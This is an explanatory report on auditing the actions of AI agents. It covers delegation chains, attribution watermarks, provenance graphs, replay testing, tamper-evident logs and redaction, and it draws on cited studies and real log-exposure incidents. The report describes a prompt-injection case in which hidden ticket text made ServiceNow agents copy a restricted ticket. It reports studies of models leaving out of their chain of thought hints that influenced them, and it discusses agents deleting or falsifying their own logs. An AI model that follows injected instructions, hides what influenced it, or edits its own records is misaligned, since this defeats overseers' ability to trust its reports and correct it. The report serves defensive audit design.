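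With prompt injection, the person who causes an agent's action may not be the person who authorized it. In AppOmni's test on ServiceNow, agents with an administrator's rights copied a restricted ticket because an ordinary user had hidden instructions in another ticket. A complete delegation chain would include the administrator and both agents but not the ordinary user, whose text caused the leak but who had delegated nothing. An investigator would also need a record of where the text the agents read came from. Booth and colleagues therefore list tracking prompts and data sources as a separate area of work from delegation.

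Some payment systems make the permission more specific. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes the user's authorisation in Google's Agent Payments Protocol as a signed mandate, tied to the contents of a transaction by a hash, a short code computed from those contents. A company could do the same with email approvals. The colleague's approval would include a hash of the draft, and the mail system would reject any message whose hash did not match. This would prove that the colleague had approved that exact text, but it would not show how the other customer's details had got into it.

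### A leak that no single agent caused

Suppose one of the company's agents publishes a report mentioning that the company cut off a business customer in a certain village for not paying its bills. Another agent, answering a question on the website, names a bakery as the company's only business customer there. Neither message on its own reveals the bakery's debt, but anyone who reads both can work it out.

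Both agents may have had valid tokens and complete delegation chains, and an auditor who examined each run separately would find nothing wrong. For outcomes with joint causes, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph that has a point for each agent, tool, service or person. An arrow connects one point to another if the first's output influenced the second's actions. The auditor then has to recover the relevant part of the graph.

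This works well if one agent tells another about the unpaid bills and the second combines that with the bakery's name. But in the example, neither agent influenced the other, so there is no arrow between them. Only the reader combines the facts. To detect this leak, the company would have to check each new message against a record of what the public had already learned from all its agents.

Replaying the events with one message removed can identify some joint causes. This leak required both the report and the website answer, so removing either one prevents it, and the test identifies both. If a third agent had also named the bakery as the only business customer in the village, removing just one of the two messages that name it would not prevent the leak, and the test would miss both messages as causes. An auditor would have to remove messages in combination, and 20 messages have more than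 a million possible combinations.

Prevention is also difficult. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a session's history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. It could stop one agent from disclosing both facts in a session, but a history limited to one session would miss two agents working separately. Someone would also have to realise in advance that the combination was sensitive. If nobody did, the person who should answer for the leak may be whoever let both agents publish facts about customers without a common check. That judgement depends on how the company organised its work and cannot be made from a token.

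### Attribution without logs

Text often becomes separated from its log, for example when someone copies an agent's email into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to recover which agent wrote which part from the text alone. The method, implicit execution tracing, puts a statistical signal into the text as each agent generates it.

Language models generate text in short pieces, which are also called tokens but have nothing to do with access tokens. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probability of each possible next piece. An auditor who holds all the keys can then calculate a number *x*ⱼ(*a*) for how well piece *j* fits the key of agent *a*. A single piece reveals little, so the method averages over a window of *w* pieces, normally 64:

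*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × the sum of *x*ⱼ(*a*) from *j* = *t* to *t* + *w* − 1

The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch of text. The method finds where one agent's passage ends and another's begins by looking for changes in the gap between the two highest averages.

The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in groups of four, five or six agents arranged as a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each of the nine combinations. The method attributed between 81.8 and 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had to infer the authors from the text without any signal, attributed at most about 32 per cent correctly. Two existing watermarking methods, which the researchers adapted by giving each agent its own key, are a better comparison. The better of the two in each setting came within about 2 to 7 percentage points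 of the new method, so most of the benefit comes from having a keyed signal at all.

In another test, the researchers removed all agent names from transcripts of failed runs and asked a model to identify the agent responsible for each failure, which is harder than identifying who wrote a passage. The model was right in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases with the recovered signals, depending on the procedure, and in 0 to 4.2 per cent without them. The scores without the signals were so low because the transcripts no longer named any agents. In a run with four agents, a random choice would be right 25 per cent of the time, so the results with the signals are still poor.

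Even with all names intact, the model identified the responsible agent in only 33 to 54 per cent of cases. Much of the difficulty is therefore in working out what caused a failure, which a better signal of authorship would not solve.

The method must also be in place before the run, in every agent whose text the auditor wants to identify. A company that rents a model from a vendor may be unable to change how the model selects its words. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced the method's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with text that had no signal. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal.

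Because of these limits, the method can serve as a fallback when logs are missing but cannot replace them. If several agents had written parts of the customer email, the signal might show which one wrote the passage with the other customer's details, provided the passage was long enough. It could not show which rows the database returned, whether a colleague approved the draft or which employee made the request, because the signal exists only in agent-generated text.

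## Whether a record can show why an agent acted

Suppose the company's record identifies which agent wrote each sentence of the customer email, which database rows it had read and which employee made the request. The recipient may still ask why the agent included another customer's address. An investigator can't answer without knowing what kind of reason the recipient wants.

### Four meanings of "reason"

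People use the word for at least four different things, and a log can hold some of them better than others:

| Meaning | In the email run | What a log can hold |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that permitted the action | Support agents may email customers about their bills | The version of the rule and the result of the check |
| The information the agent had read | Two customers' rows, a stored note, the outside service's reply | All of it, but not which parts made a difference |
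| The text the model wrote before acting | "I'll confirm the address on file" | The text, if the model's provider supplies it |
| The computation that produced the choice | Calculations inside the model | Nothing that an auditor could read as a reason |

The rule explains why the company's software let the email through, but not why the model proposed it. The harness assembles the prompt, so it can easily store a copy of what the agent read. However, a long prompt may contain hundreds of facts that had no effect on the proposal. The model's written reasoning comes closest to what people normally mean by a reason, but the log proves only that the model wrote it.

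A company that rents a model does not receive the model's intermediate calculations. A company that runs its own model could store them all, but it would have an enormous list of numbers that doesn't explain why the agent acted. Investigators can learn more by testing how the model's output changes when they change its input.

### From document to claim to action

Nian and colleagues point out that a trace usually records what each step did but not what it relied on. Provenance graphs are meant to add those dependencies. In the version Wang and colleagues define, each node is either a piece of content, such as a database row or a claim, or a step, such as a query. Nine types of link connect the nodes.

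Suppose the customer had asked why the bill went up. The database returned the customer's own row, which listed a late fee, and another customer's row, which contained the address 12 Mill Lane. The email then blamed the late fee and said that the bill had gone to 12 Mill Lane. An investigator could build the graph as follows:

1. List the content (the request, both rows, the stored note, the two claims and the finished email) and the steps (querying, drafting and sending).
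2. Add the links that software can log. The query *generated* the rows. The drafting step *used* the request, the rows and the note, and generated the email. The sending step used the email.
3. Compare the texts to see what each claim *derives* from. The claim about the fee matches the customer's own row, and the address matches the other customer's.
4. Judge whether each source *supports* its claim. The customer's row supports the claim about the fee. The other row does not support the claim about the address, because it says where somebody else lives.
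5. Follow the claims into the action. Both became part of the email, which the sending step used.

The graph now connects the other customer's row to a claim, the claim to the email, and the email to the send. It also shows that the address has a real source, which an invented address would not have, but that the source does not support what the email said about it. Wang and colleagues call this pattern an attributable hallucination.

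Two further types of link are causal. A step *depends on* something if the agent would have done the step differently without it, and something *triggers* a step if the step would not otherwise have happened. The last three types record that two pieces of content contradict each other, that one makes another unusable, or that a new version has replaced an old one. These three are useful mainly for stored memory, where a note may be out of date.

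These links are not equally reliable, so Wang and colleagues label each with its origin. Software can log that the drafting step used a row, but a person or a model has to infer later that the address derives from that row. If the stored note also contained 12 Mill Lane, comparing the texts would not show which was the source. The least reliable links are those the agent declares, for example by citing a row, because it may cite a source it did not use.

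Even a log of every word the model generated would not remove this uncertainty, because it would not show whether the draft depended on the row. Wang and colleagues therefore advise companies that need to reconstruct the reasons for an action to keep logging at the level of steps, and to spend the rest of the budget on making runs replayable and on a fixed procedure for judging support.

It is also hard to know how well any system builds these graphs. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 entries for benchmarks and found that none tests the complete chain from evidence, tool results and memory to claims, actions and repairs. To earn their top rating for links, a group of benchmarks needed at least one that supplied correct answers for three of the nine link types. No group earned it, and each benchmark that covered links covered only one type. A vendor can therefore test whether its product finds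 the source that supports a claim, but the catalogue contains no standard test of the whole path from a database row to a sent email.

The catalogue may have missed something, because Wang and colleagues found their material by following citations from 15 starting works and rated it together, without an independent second rater. But such a test is also hard to build, because one run can have several defensible graphs. People disagree, for example, about whether an unnecessary passage in the prompt counts as a dependency. A score against a single "correct" graph would partly measure how well the people who drew it agreed with each other.

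### What the model writes before it acts

Developers train many models to write a chain of thought, which is text that comes before an answer or a tool call. In the email run, it might include "The address on file is 12 Mill Lane, so I'll confirm it", which would lead an investigator straight to a row with that address. How far an investigator can rely on this text depends on how often models leave out something that influenced them.

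Researchers can test whether a chain of thought reports what influenced an answer by giving a model a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. They select the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not necessarily complete.

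Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The 41,832 runs come to seven per model for each question, enough for one without a hint and one with each type. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. To decide whether a model had acknowledged the hint, software first searched for telltale phrases, and then a panel of three language models judged the text.

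The share of cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 53.9 per cent for sycophancy hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, and 35.5 per cent for one other type.

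Most of these rates are higher than those from 2025, but this does not show that models have become more candid. The two experiments tested mostly different models, and the results depend heavily on who or what judges the cases. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

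Which text a company stores also matters. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the visible answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the chain of thought is usually much longer, so a keyword is more likely to appear there, while a visible answer to a multiple-choice question does not need to discuss the hint.

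*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same dataset, reports that the two texts diverged in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases. The figure was 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and 92.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which acknowledged hints most often in Young's study. The paper counts any wrong answer that matches the hint, so these figures may include mistakes the model would have made without it. Even so, a company that keeps only its agents' visible messages would probably lose many of the acknowledgements. Keeping the chain of thought also has a drawback, since it may repeat customers' private data.

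Young's questions had four possible answers and involved no tools, so his rates do not directly apply to agents. A billing row also differs from a planted hint because the agent needs it for the task and has no obvious reason to leave it out. But Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logical puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If agents behave the same way, a stored note that merely made the email easier to write might never appear in the chain of thought.

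Baker and colleagues argue that an incomplete chain of thought can still be highly informative for monitoring. This is plausible because a monitor only needs signs of misconduct, such as a plan to get around an approval check, not a full account of everything that influenced the agent. However, OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable.

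An investigator auditing a leak can learn more from what an agent's chain of thought mentions than from what it omits. If the chain of thought behind an email mentions an address on file, the investigator can compare that address with the database rows in the trace. But a stored note may have influenced the email even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

### Rerunning the case with one input changed

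An investigator can test whether the other customer's row caused the error by rerunning the drafting step without that row and keeping everything else the same. If the address disappears from the draft, the row probably caused the error. If the address remains, it came from somewhere else, perhaps the stored note. When the row and the note both contain the address, the investigator also has to try removing them together.

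Wang and colleagues review AgenTracer, a system that uses replay and deliberately introduced faults to identify which agent and which step were responsible for a failure. These findings are conclusions from an experiment. A log can record that a subagent sent a message, but not whether the outcome would have been different without the message.

A single rerun proves little, because random sampling means a model may write something different each time. Raza and colleagues note that this randomness has benefits, such as more varied output, so developers have reasons to keep it. The investigator therefore has to compare rates across reruns. The effect of the row is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the share of reruns that disclose the address when the row is present and *q* is the share when it is absent.

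Suppose the agent discloses the address in 30 per cent of reruns with the row. A single clean rerun without the row is weak evidence, since 70 per cent of reruns would be clean even if removing the row had no effect. If it had no effect, the probability that *n* reruns are all clean would be 0.7ⁿ, or about 4 per cent when *n* is 9. Testing ten inputs separately this way would take 90 reruns, plus those needed to estimate *p*.

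An investigator can reduce the variation by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Young did this in his experiment and also fixed the starting point of the random number generator. But if the agent originally ran at a higher temperature, the test uses a different setup. The address might never appear at temperature zero, even though it appeared in one email out of twenty in normal use.

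The investigator also needs the same model, standing instructions and tool descriptions. If the provider has withdrawn or altered the model, a rerun on its successor shows what the successor does with the input. That may help the company decide whether the fault still exists, but it is poor evidence of what caused the original email. Recording the model version helps only while the provider still offers that version.

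The billing database may have changed since the leak, and a live rerun could send the customer a second email. The investigator can avoid both problems by disconnecting the tools and supplying the results stored during the original run. This works well for a single drafting step. In a longer replay, however, removing a row may lead the agent to make a new query that has no stored result. The investigator then has to invent a result, query the current database or stop the replay.

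Replay is therefore most reliable for short stretches of a run with complete stored inputs. It can show which input made a difference, but not how the model's calculations turned that input into a sentence. Knowing the input is usually more useful to a company trying to prevent the next leak, because the company can change the query but often cannot change the model.

### Does an audit need reasons?

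One view is that nobody can audit a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Two agents might send identical emails, one because it confused two rows of data and the other because it followed an attacker's hidden instruction. An audit that treated the two runs alike would miss the most important difference between them.

The opposing view is that recorded actions, inputs and permissions are enough to assign responsibility, as they are for employees. An employer can establish what a clerk read, sent and had permission to do without inspecting the clerk's brain. Nian and colleagues similarly leave the model's internal states out of their framework for agents.

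When an agent leaks data through steps that were all permitted, a record of its actions and permissions is not enough by itself to show that anything went wrong. For example, the recruiting coordinator's agent had permission for every step it took in sending a hiring manager details from a candidate's background check.

But the audit needs a suitable rule here rather than the model's reasons. The recruiting company could forbid an agent that has read a background check from messaging a hiring manager unless a person reviews the message. Checking this rule, like the earlier one about messages that leave the company, requires only the right fields in the log.

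That rule would also catch harmless updates that mention nothing from the background check. A narrower rule would forbid only messages whose content derives from the check. Applying it would take judgement, because someone has to compare the message with the document, but they still wouldn't need to know why the model included the details. A provenance graph would help with the comparison, but one that focuses on whether sources support the message could mislead the auditor, because a message can be a leak even if the background check fully supports every sentence in it.

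If the company had neither rule, it could probably still rely on a human recruiter's general duty of confidentiality and ask the recruiter to explain. An agent is less comparable to an employee here, because it cannot bear responsibility and its explanation may leave out what influenced it. Questions about responsibility then concern people, such as whoever gave the agent access to background checks without restricting their use. Those people can explain their reasons, which the company can record when it grants the access.

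The reasons for the agent's behaviour matter more for the repair. The coordinator's request may have asked for too much detail, a document may have contained a hidden instruction, or the agent may have had no information about what hiring managers are allowed to know. Each explanation calls for a different change, and the company can test them by rerunning the case with a narrower request, without the suspicious passage, or with an explicit privacy rule. It cannot do this with a human recruiter, because the recruiter would remember the first attempt.

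By this test, recorded actions and inputs are enough to establish the leak, as long as the company has a rule about where the information may go, but they can't establish whether an agent broke a rule about the reasons for a decision. Suppose the agent may read background checks to confirm candidates' identities but may not use them to rank candidates. The log would show the same document and the same ranking whether or not the agent had broken the rule. An auditor would have to compare many rankings made with and without the background check. A chain of thought that never mentioned the check would not be enough to clear the agent.

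## Keeping the record trustworthy without making it a leak

To compare rankings made with and without the background check, the auditor needs documents and prompts from many past runs, and some assurance that nobody has edited them since. A company that keeps these records creates a second collection of background checks, which somebody could steal or leave open to the internet. The customer email case has the same problem, because the stored query results that show the agent read another customer's address also contain that address.

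Good evidence is detailed and hard to alter, but a company should hold as little customer data as it can and be able to delete it. The same log entry often has to meet both demands. Most ways of reconciling them rely on a hash, which is a short code computed from a text. The company can store the hash separately from the text, and an auditor can use it to check whether the text has changed.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

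The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions. This keeps careless users and faulty programs from altering the record. However, a reader outside the company has to trust that no administrator turned the restriction off, edited an entry and turned it back on, because the log would not show it.

A hash chain makes such an edit detectable from the log itself. With SHA-256, a common method of computing hashes, every input produces a code of 256 bits, and changing one character of the input produces an unrelated code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

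*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i* and H is the hash function. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) build their audit trails this way in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. Their first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.

A much simpler rule shows how this works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the entry and keep the last three digits, starting from a hash of 0. Suppose the log of the email run has three entries, and someone hides the faulty query by changing the second from 2 to 1:

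| Entry | Number in the entry | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account requested | 1187 | 187 | 187 |
| Customers whose rows came back | 2, changed to 1 | 311 | 310 |
| Emails sent | 1 | 178 | 171 |

The original second hash, 311, is the last three digits of 7 × 187 + 2 = 1311. An auditor who recomputes it from the edited entry gets 310, which does not match the stored hash. If the forger replaces the stored hash with 310, the third entry no longer matches, because the auditor gets 171 instead of 178. The forger therefore has to rewrite every later hash as well.

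This rule is easy to defeat, since changing the 2 to 1002 would leave the hash at 311. SHA-256 prevents that trick but not a complete rewrite. The hash function contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can change an entry and recompute every later hash, making the forged chain as consistent as the original. Only someone who kept the old final hash, 178, can tell the two apart.

### Signatures and Merkle trees

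The logging software adds a digital signature to each hash using a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who can edit the file but lacks the private key cannot sign the new hashes. Because each hash depends on all the entries before it, one signature on the latest hash covers the whole chain up to that point. If several organisations write to the same trail, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each sign its own entries.

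Nian and colleagues rate the integrity of a record from 0 to 3, where 0 is no protection, 1 is append-only, 2 is a hash chain and 3 is signatures. They place their own gateway, Aegis, at level 3 because it both chains and signs its records, which added little delay in their test. Signatures alone would be weaker than their position on the scale implies, because someone could delete a separately signed entry and the remaining signatures would still be valid. The entries also need a chain, or at least consecutive numbers, to reveal the gap.

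Chains are inconvenient when a reader wants to check only one entry. To show that an entry halfway through a chain of a million belongs there, a company would have to hand over the half a million entries after it, most of which would concern other customers. The reader needs those entries to recompute the latest hash.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries:

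- *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ are the hashes of the entries
- *h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)
- root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company supplies that entry along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The reader computes *h*₃ from the entry, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to get the root. If the result matches a root the company published earlier, the entry was in the log at that time.

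The proof takes one hash for each level of the tree. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so a million entries need only 20 levels (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The company can prove that an entry is among a million by supplying 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similarly short list of hashes can show that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's.

### What a valid record leaves open

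These methods protect entries only after a program has written them. They cannot detect events that were never logged or fields that the program left out. Microsoft's Copilot records that lacked a file name would have passed every check described above, because nobody had altered them.

The log's writer may also have been dishonest. If the operator configures the logging software to record one row whenever the database returns two, each false entry still gets a valid hash and signature. An entry's timestamp is no more reliable than the clock that supplied it. Wang and colleagues also point out that protecting a provenance graph from changes does not correct a link that somebody inferred wrongly.

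Deleting entries from the end of a log is harder to detect than editing one in the middle. If someone deletes the third entry in the example, the first two still have the correct hashes, 187 and 311, and the log looks as if the agent sent no email. Ojewale and colleagues claim that auditors can recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but for truncation this is true only if the auditor already knows the latest hash or the number of entries. Their checking program reports how many entries it examined, but the auditor needs a trustworthy count to compare with that number.

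### Outside witnesses

A company can solve the problem of truncation and complete rewrites by regularly giving the log's latest hash and entry count to a witness it doesn't control, such as an auditor, a major customer or a timestamping service. The witness doesn't need to see any entries, so this discloses almost nothing about customers. Ojewale and colleagues briefly mention timestamping and transparency services as a way to strengthen a log kept in ordinary files.

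Suppose a witness received the entry count, 3, and the final hash, 178, at 11:00. If someone later removes the last entry, the count no longer matches. If someone changes the second entry and rewrites everything after it, the final hash becomes 171, which does not match either. The witness's copy also shows that the entries existed by 11:00, so the company cannot have written them after the complaint arrived.

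Anyone who rewrites the log before the next report goes out can still escape detection, so hourly reports leave a forger up to an hour. A company could also keep two chains, show one to the witness and the other to a customer, and hope the two never compare hashes. This is a reason to use several witnesses or publish the hashes publicly. Even several witnesses cannot show that the entries were true when the company wrote them.

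Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers for companies that don't want to share their logs. A model's developer could publish a signed reference to a log entry, along with a few harmless fields such as the model version, and keep the entry itself private. An auditor examining a customer's agent could then check that the two companies' records refer to the same event. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest that a neutral party could run a shared ledger for a whole supply chain.

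### Why the agent must not write its own log

An agent that can edit its log can remove evidence of its own mistakes, even without intending to deceive. In a prompt injection attack, hidden instructions could direct it to delete the last ten lines. A coding agent asked to free up disk space might delete old log files because they are large. If an agent can also read the key used to sign the log, it can produce false entries that pass every signature check.

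The logging software therefore needs a separate account and a key that the agent cannot read, and should preferably run on another machine. The agent should be able to affect the log only by taking actions, which the software records. A gateway between the agent and its tools suits this arrangement. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a commercial gateway that needs no logging code in the agent. Its records can be stored in the same table as traces sent by the agents' own software. Investigators should distinguish between the two, because a compromised agent could have falsified its own traces but not the gateway's records.

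Some systems save an agent's state at intervals to restore it after a failure, and Wang and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can exploit this. If the log were part of the saved state, restoring an earlier version would erase the record of everything the agent had done since.

Even a separate logger has to copy text that the agent or an attacker chose, such as the subject line of an email. If the log is a plain text file, a subject line containing a line break could create a fake entry, such as one stating that a colleague had approved the message. Structured formats prevent this by marking where each field begins and ends. They do not protect a language model that reviews the log, because the model will still read any instructions hidden in the copied text. The reviewing model should therefore have no tools that can send data or change records.

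### How rarely agent systems protect their records

The trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed in January 2026 covers the whole life of a language model, from its training data to its daily operation. Software writes some of the entries, such as the start of a training run or a change of settings. People add others through a separate command when they approve a release, waive a rule or vouch for something like a licence, and they must give their reasons. Keeping both kinds of entry in one chain would also be useful for agents, because nobody could add a backdated approval without breaking the chain.

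Ojewale and colleagues also released a small Python library that implements part of the design. It shows that developers can add such a trail with a few lines of code, but not that the trail would hold up in a dispute. The paper illustrates the trail's value with two invented cases: a bank's assistant that recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and a hospital's note-writing assistant that may have contributed to delayed follow-up care. It reports no trials with auditors and no measurements of speed. Nian and colleagues object that the event types suit developing a model rather than running an agent, since they include completed deployments but not tool calls, retries or handoffs. A company could add its own types through the library's general-purpose logger, but would have to design them itself.

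Published agent systems rarely offer even this much. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records with cryptography or made changes to them detectable. Some of the others had little reason to, because they were safety tests run before deployment or procedures for auditing a developer's organisation. Wang and colleagues compared systems for recording and tracing agents, where the omission matters more. None of the descriptions in their 27-entry comparison established that traces were tamper-evident, or that they were attested, meaning that they carry proof of their origin that an outsider can check.

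Both surveys rely on researchers' descriptions of their own systems, and those descriptions may omit some protections. The surveys do not cover companies' internal practices, and many companies can already buy append-only storage. The surveys also overlap, since Wang and colleagues cite both other papers as early work on the problem. Still, a company that adopts one of these systems as published should assume that its administrators can edit the traces. Wang and colleagues consider editable traces adequate for debugging, where the people who read the trace also produced it, but not for an audit.

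### Logs that became leaks

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek's databases without a password (Fortune, 2025). One table, called "log_stream", held more than a million entries dating from 6 January. They included users' chat histories, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems, all in plain text. One column contained span names, so the entries were probably traces that engineers used to monitor the service. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database.

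Visitors also had full control over the database's operations. Wiz did not run intrusive queries to test this, but an outsider could presumably have changed or deleted log entries as well as read them. The missing password therefore exposed the users and made the log unreliable as evidence.

A similar exposure came to light in 2026 at 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through a single account. Cybernews researchers found that the company had left 17.6 million files in publicly accessible storage, according to the outlet's *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. Most of the 22.72 terabytes was images, video and audio, but the files also included more than 144,000 chat logs. These contained prompts, replies, times, the model used and its cost, and in some cases users' birth dates, contact details and home addresses. Some of the logs came from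 a manufacturer's customer support chatbot, so people who had never heard of 302.ai may have had their messages exposed.

The researchers found the files in early August and saw that the company had closed the storage a month later, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. Cybernews had no evidence that criminals had copied the data. The company had not replied to its questions, and it is not publicly known how long the files were accessible.

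Other cases from early 2026 involved similar data. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that anyone with a Gmail account could read children's conversations with toys made by the company Bondu. It adds that thousands of control panels for Moltbot, an open-source agent, were open to the internet and exposed chat histories and access tokens for connected services. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* describes how a researcher could access about 300 million messages from the app Chat & Ask AI. Those messages were in the app's ordinary storage, not in a log kept for audits.

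As far as these reports show, none of the companies had built an audit trail in the strict sense, but a detailed audit trail for an agent would hold much of the same material as the exposed logs, along with the results of database queries. These cases can't show how often logs leak, because researchers report the open databases they find but not the closed ones they try. In most of these cases, the mistake was basic. Nobody had to break any encryption, and an ordinary access restriction would have kept out the people who found the data.

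A record of approvals can leak secrets as well. When a developer tells the coding agent Claude Code to run a command and not to ask again, the agent saves the exact command in a settings file. The exact command is the most useful detail of an approval for an auditor, but it can include a password. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of such files on GitHub, containing 2,539 secrets across about 2 per cent of the affected code repositories. One was the owner's password for a database of medical records.

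### Redaction before storage

The safest way to protect a password in a log is never to store it there. Redaction software removes the sensitive parts of each entry before anything is written to disk. Redaction has to happen before the hash is computed, because removing a word afterwards would change the entry and break the hash chain. It also has to cover every path into storage, including the debugging files that developers forget about.

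Most such software searches for patterns, such as known key formats or long random strings. Apiiro found that common scanners mostly missed passwords that appeared as ordinary words in a command. Names, addresses and personal preferences are even harder to detect because they have no fixed format.

Designers can instead list the fields that the log may contain, such as the tool, the account number, the class of data and the number of rows, and drop everything else. This is more reliable because nobody has to predict what a secret will look like. Ojewale and colleagues likewise recommend metadata over raw text. But the log then omits whatever the designers did not expect to need. In the customer email case, a list drawn up for database queries would probably not include a field for a note from the agent's memory.

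Redaction can also remove evidence that an investigator needs. If the software replaces every address with "[ADDRESS]", the log shows that the agent read two addresses and wrote one, but not which one it wrote. The software can avoid this by giving each address its own label and using that label throughout the run. If 12 Mill Lane becomes "ADDRESS-2" both in the other customer's row and in the email, the investigator can see the leak without seeing the address. However, the software may fail to recognise a reworded version, such as "your house on Mill Lane".

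The investigator also can't rerun the drafting step exactly, since the model would receive labels instead of the original text. The log should still record the class of any data the software removes, because some rules depend on it. The choice is easier for passwords, because investigators need to know which password the agent read, and a name such as "production database password" identifies it. If the password itself gets into the log, the company has to replace it even after deleting the entry, because someone may already have copied it.

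### Separate stores and restricted access

Some investigations need the full text of prompts, tool results and messages. A company can encrypt this text and store it separately from metadata such as the time, agent, tool, data class and approval. Each metadata entry contains a reference to the text and a hash of it, so an investigator can find the text and check that it has not changed. Similarly, the part of Ojewale and colleagues' library that monitors a deployed model logs hashes of each request and reply, and can include a short preview that it hides by default.

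Most reviews then need only the metadata. A reviewer can see that the agent sent an email without approval after reading customer data, and ask for the text only if the case requires it. Snowflake's gateway similarly lets a company show full prompts and replies only to staff in approved roles. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the system should record each export of part of the log as a new entry, so the company can later tell who read the evidence.

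This arrangement slows investigations, because the person who notices a problem may have to wait for someone with permission to open the text. The delay matters if an agent is still sending out data. Patterns that appear only in the text are also harder to find. In the case of the bakery's unpaid bills, a reviewer with only metadata would see two permitted messages and have no reason to ask for the text of either.

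Metadata can also expose personal information. A log entry showing that an agent opened a named employee's medical certificate reveals something about that employee even if the log doesn't contain the certificate. Replacing names with internal numbers reduces the damage if an outsider gets the log, but colleagues may still be able to look up the numbers.

### Retention limits

Deleting text after a set period limits how much a leak can expose. If a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, a store that keeps the text for a year holds 3.65 million runs, while one that keeps it for 30 days holds 300,000. A short retention period can still leave a lot exposed, so the store also needs a password. The DeepSeek table held more than a million entries from only about three weeks.

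But people often discover leaks late. Breached organisations in IBM's 2025 study took an average of 181 days to identify the breach. With a 30-day limit, the text would have been gone for five months by then, and investigators would have only the metadata. A company can keep metadata for longer, subject to any legal minimum or maximum, and stop deleting related text as soon as it receives a complaint. Stopping deletion would work in the customer email case, where the complaint came the next day, but not for a leak that nobody reports.

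A company's own limits also do not apply to the other companies that receive its prompts. From July to November 2026, researchers led by HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and web addresses to AI providers, and watched for anyone using them. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, some resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with standard logging features. Attackers had also compromised at least three providers. They took a couple of hundred of the fake keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests.

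Settings meant to prevent storage did not reliably prevent it. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, relaying an Ars Technica report, says that systems belonging to one Chinese AI laboratory visited the secret addresses after more than half of all requests to its models, and after about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. Each secret went to only one provider in one request, so Moore could tell which request had exposed it. The experiment shows that a company should not treat a provider's no-retention setting as proof of deletion, although, as Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes, it does not show that all providers leak.

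The same method can protect a company's own log. If the company plants a fake customer record or a fake key among the entries, any attempt to use it suggests that someone has read the log without permission. The log remains just as useful to investigators, as long as they know which entries are fake.

### Deleting the text while the chain still verifies

Retention limits seem to conflict with hash chains, since deleting an entry breaks the chain. The solution is to chain a hash of the text instead of the text itself. For each entry, the software generates a long random number, called a salt, and computes

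*c*ᵢ = H(*s*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is the salt and *t*ᵢ is the sensitive text. The chain contains the metadata and *c*ᵢ. The text and the salt go into the separate store.

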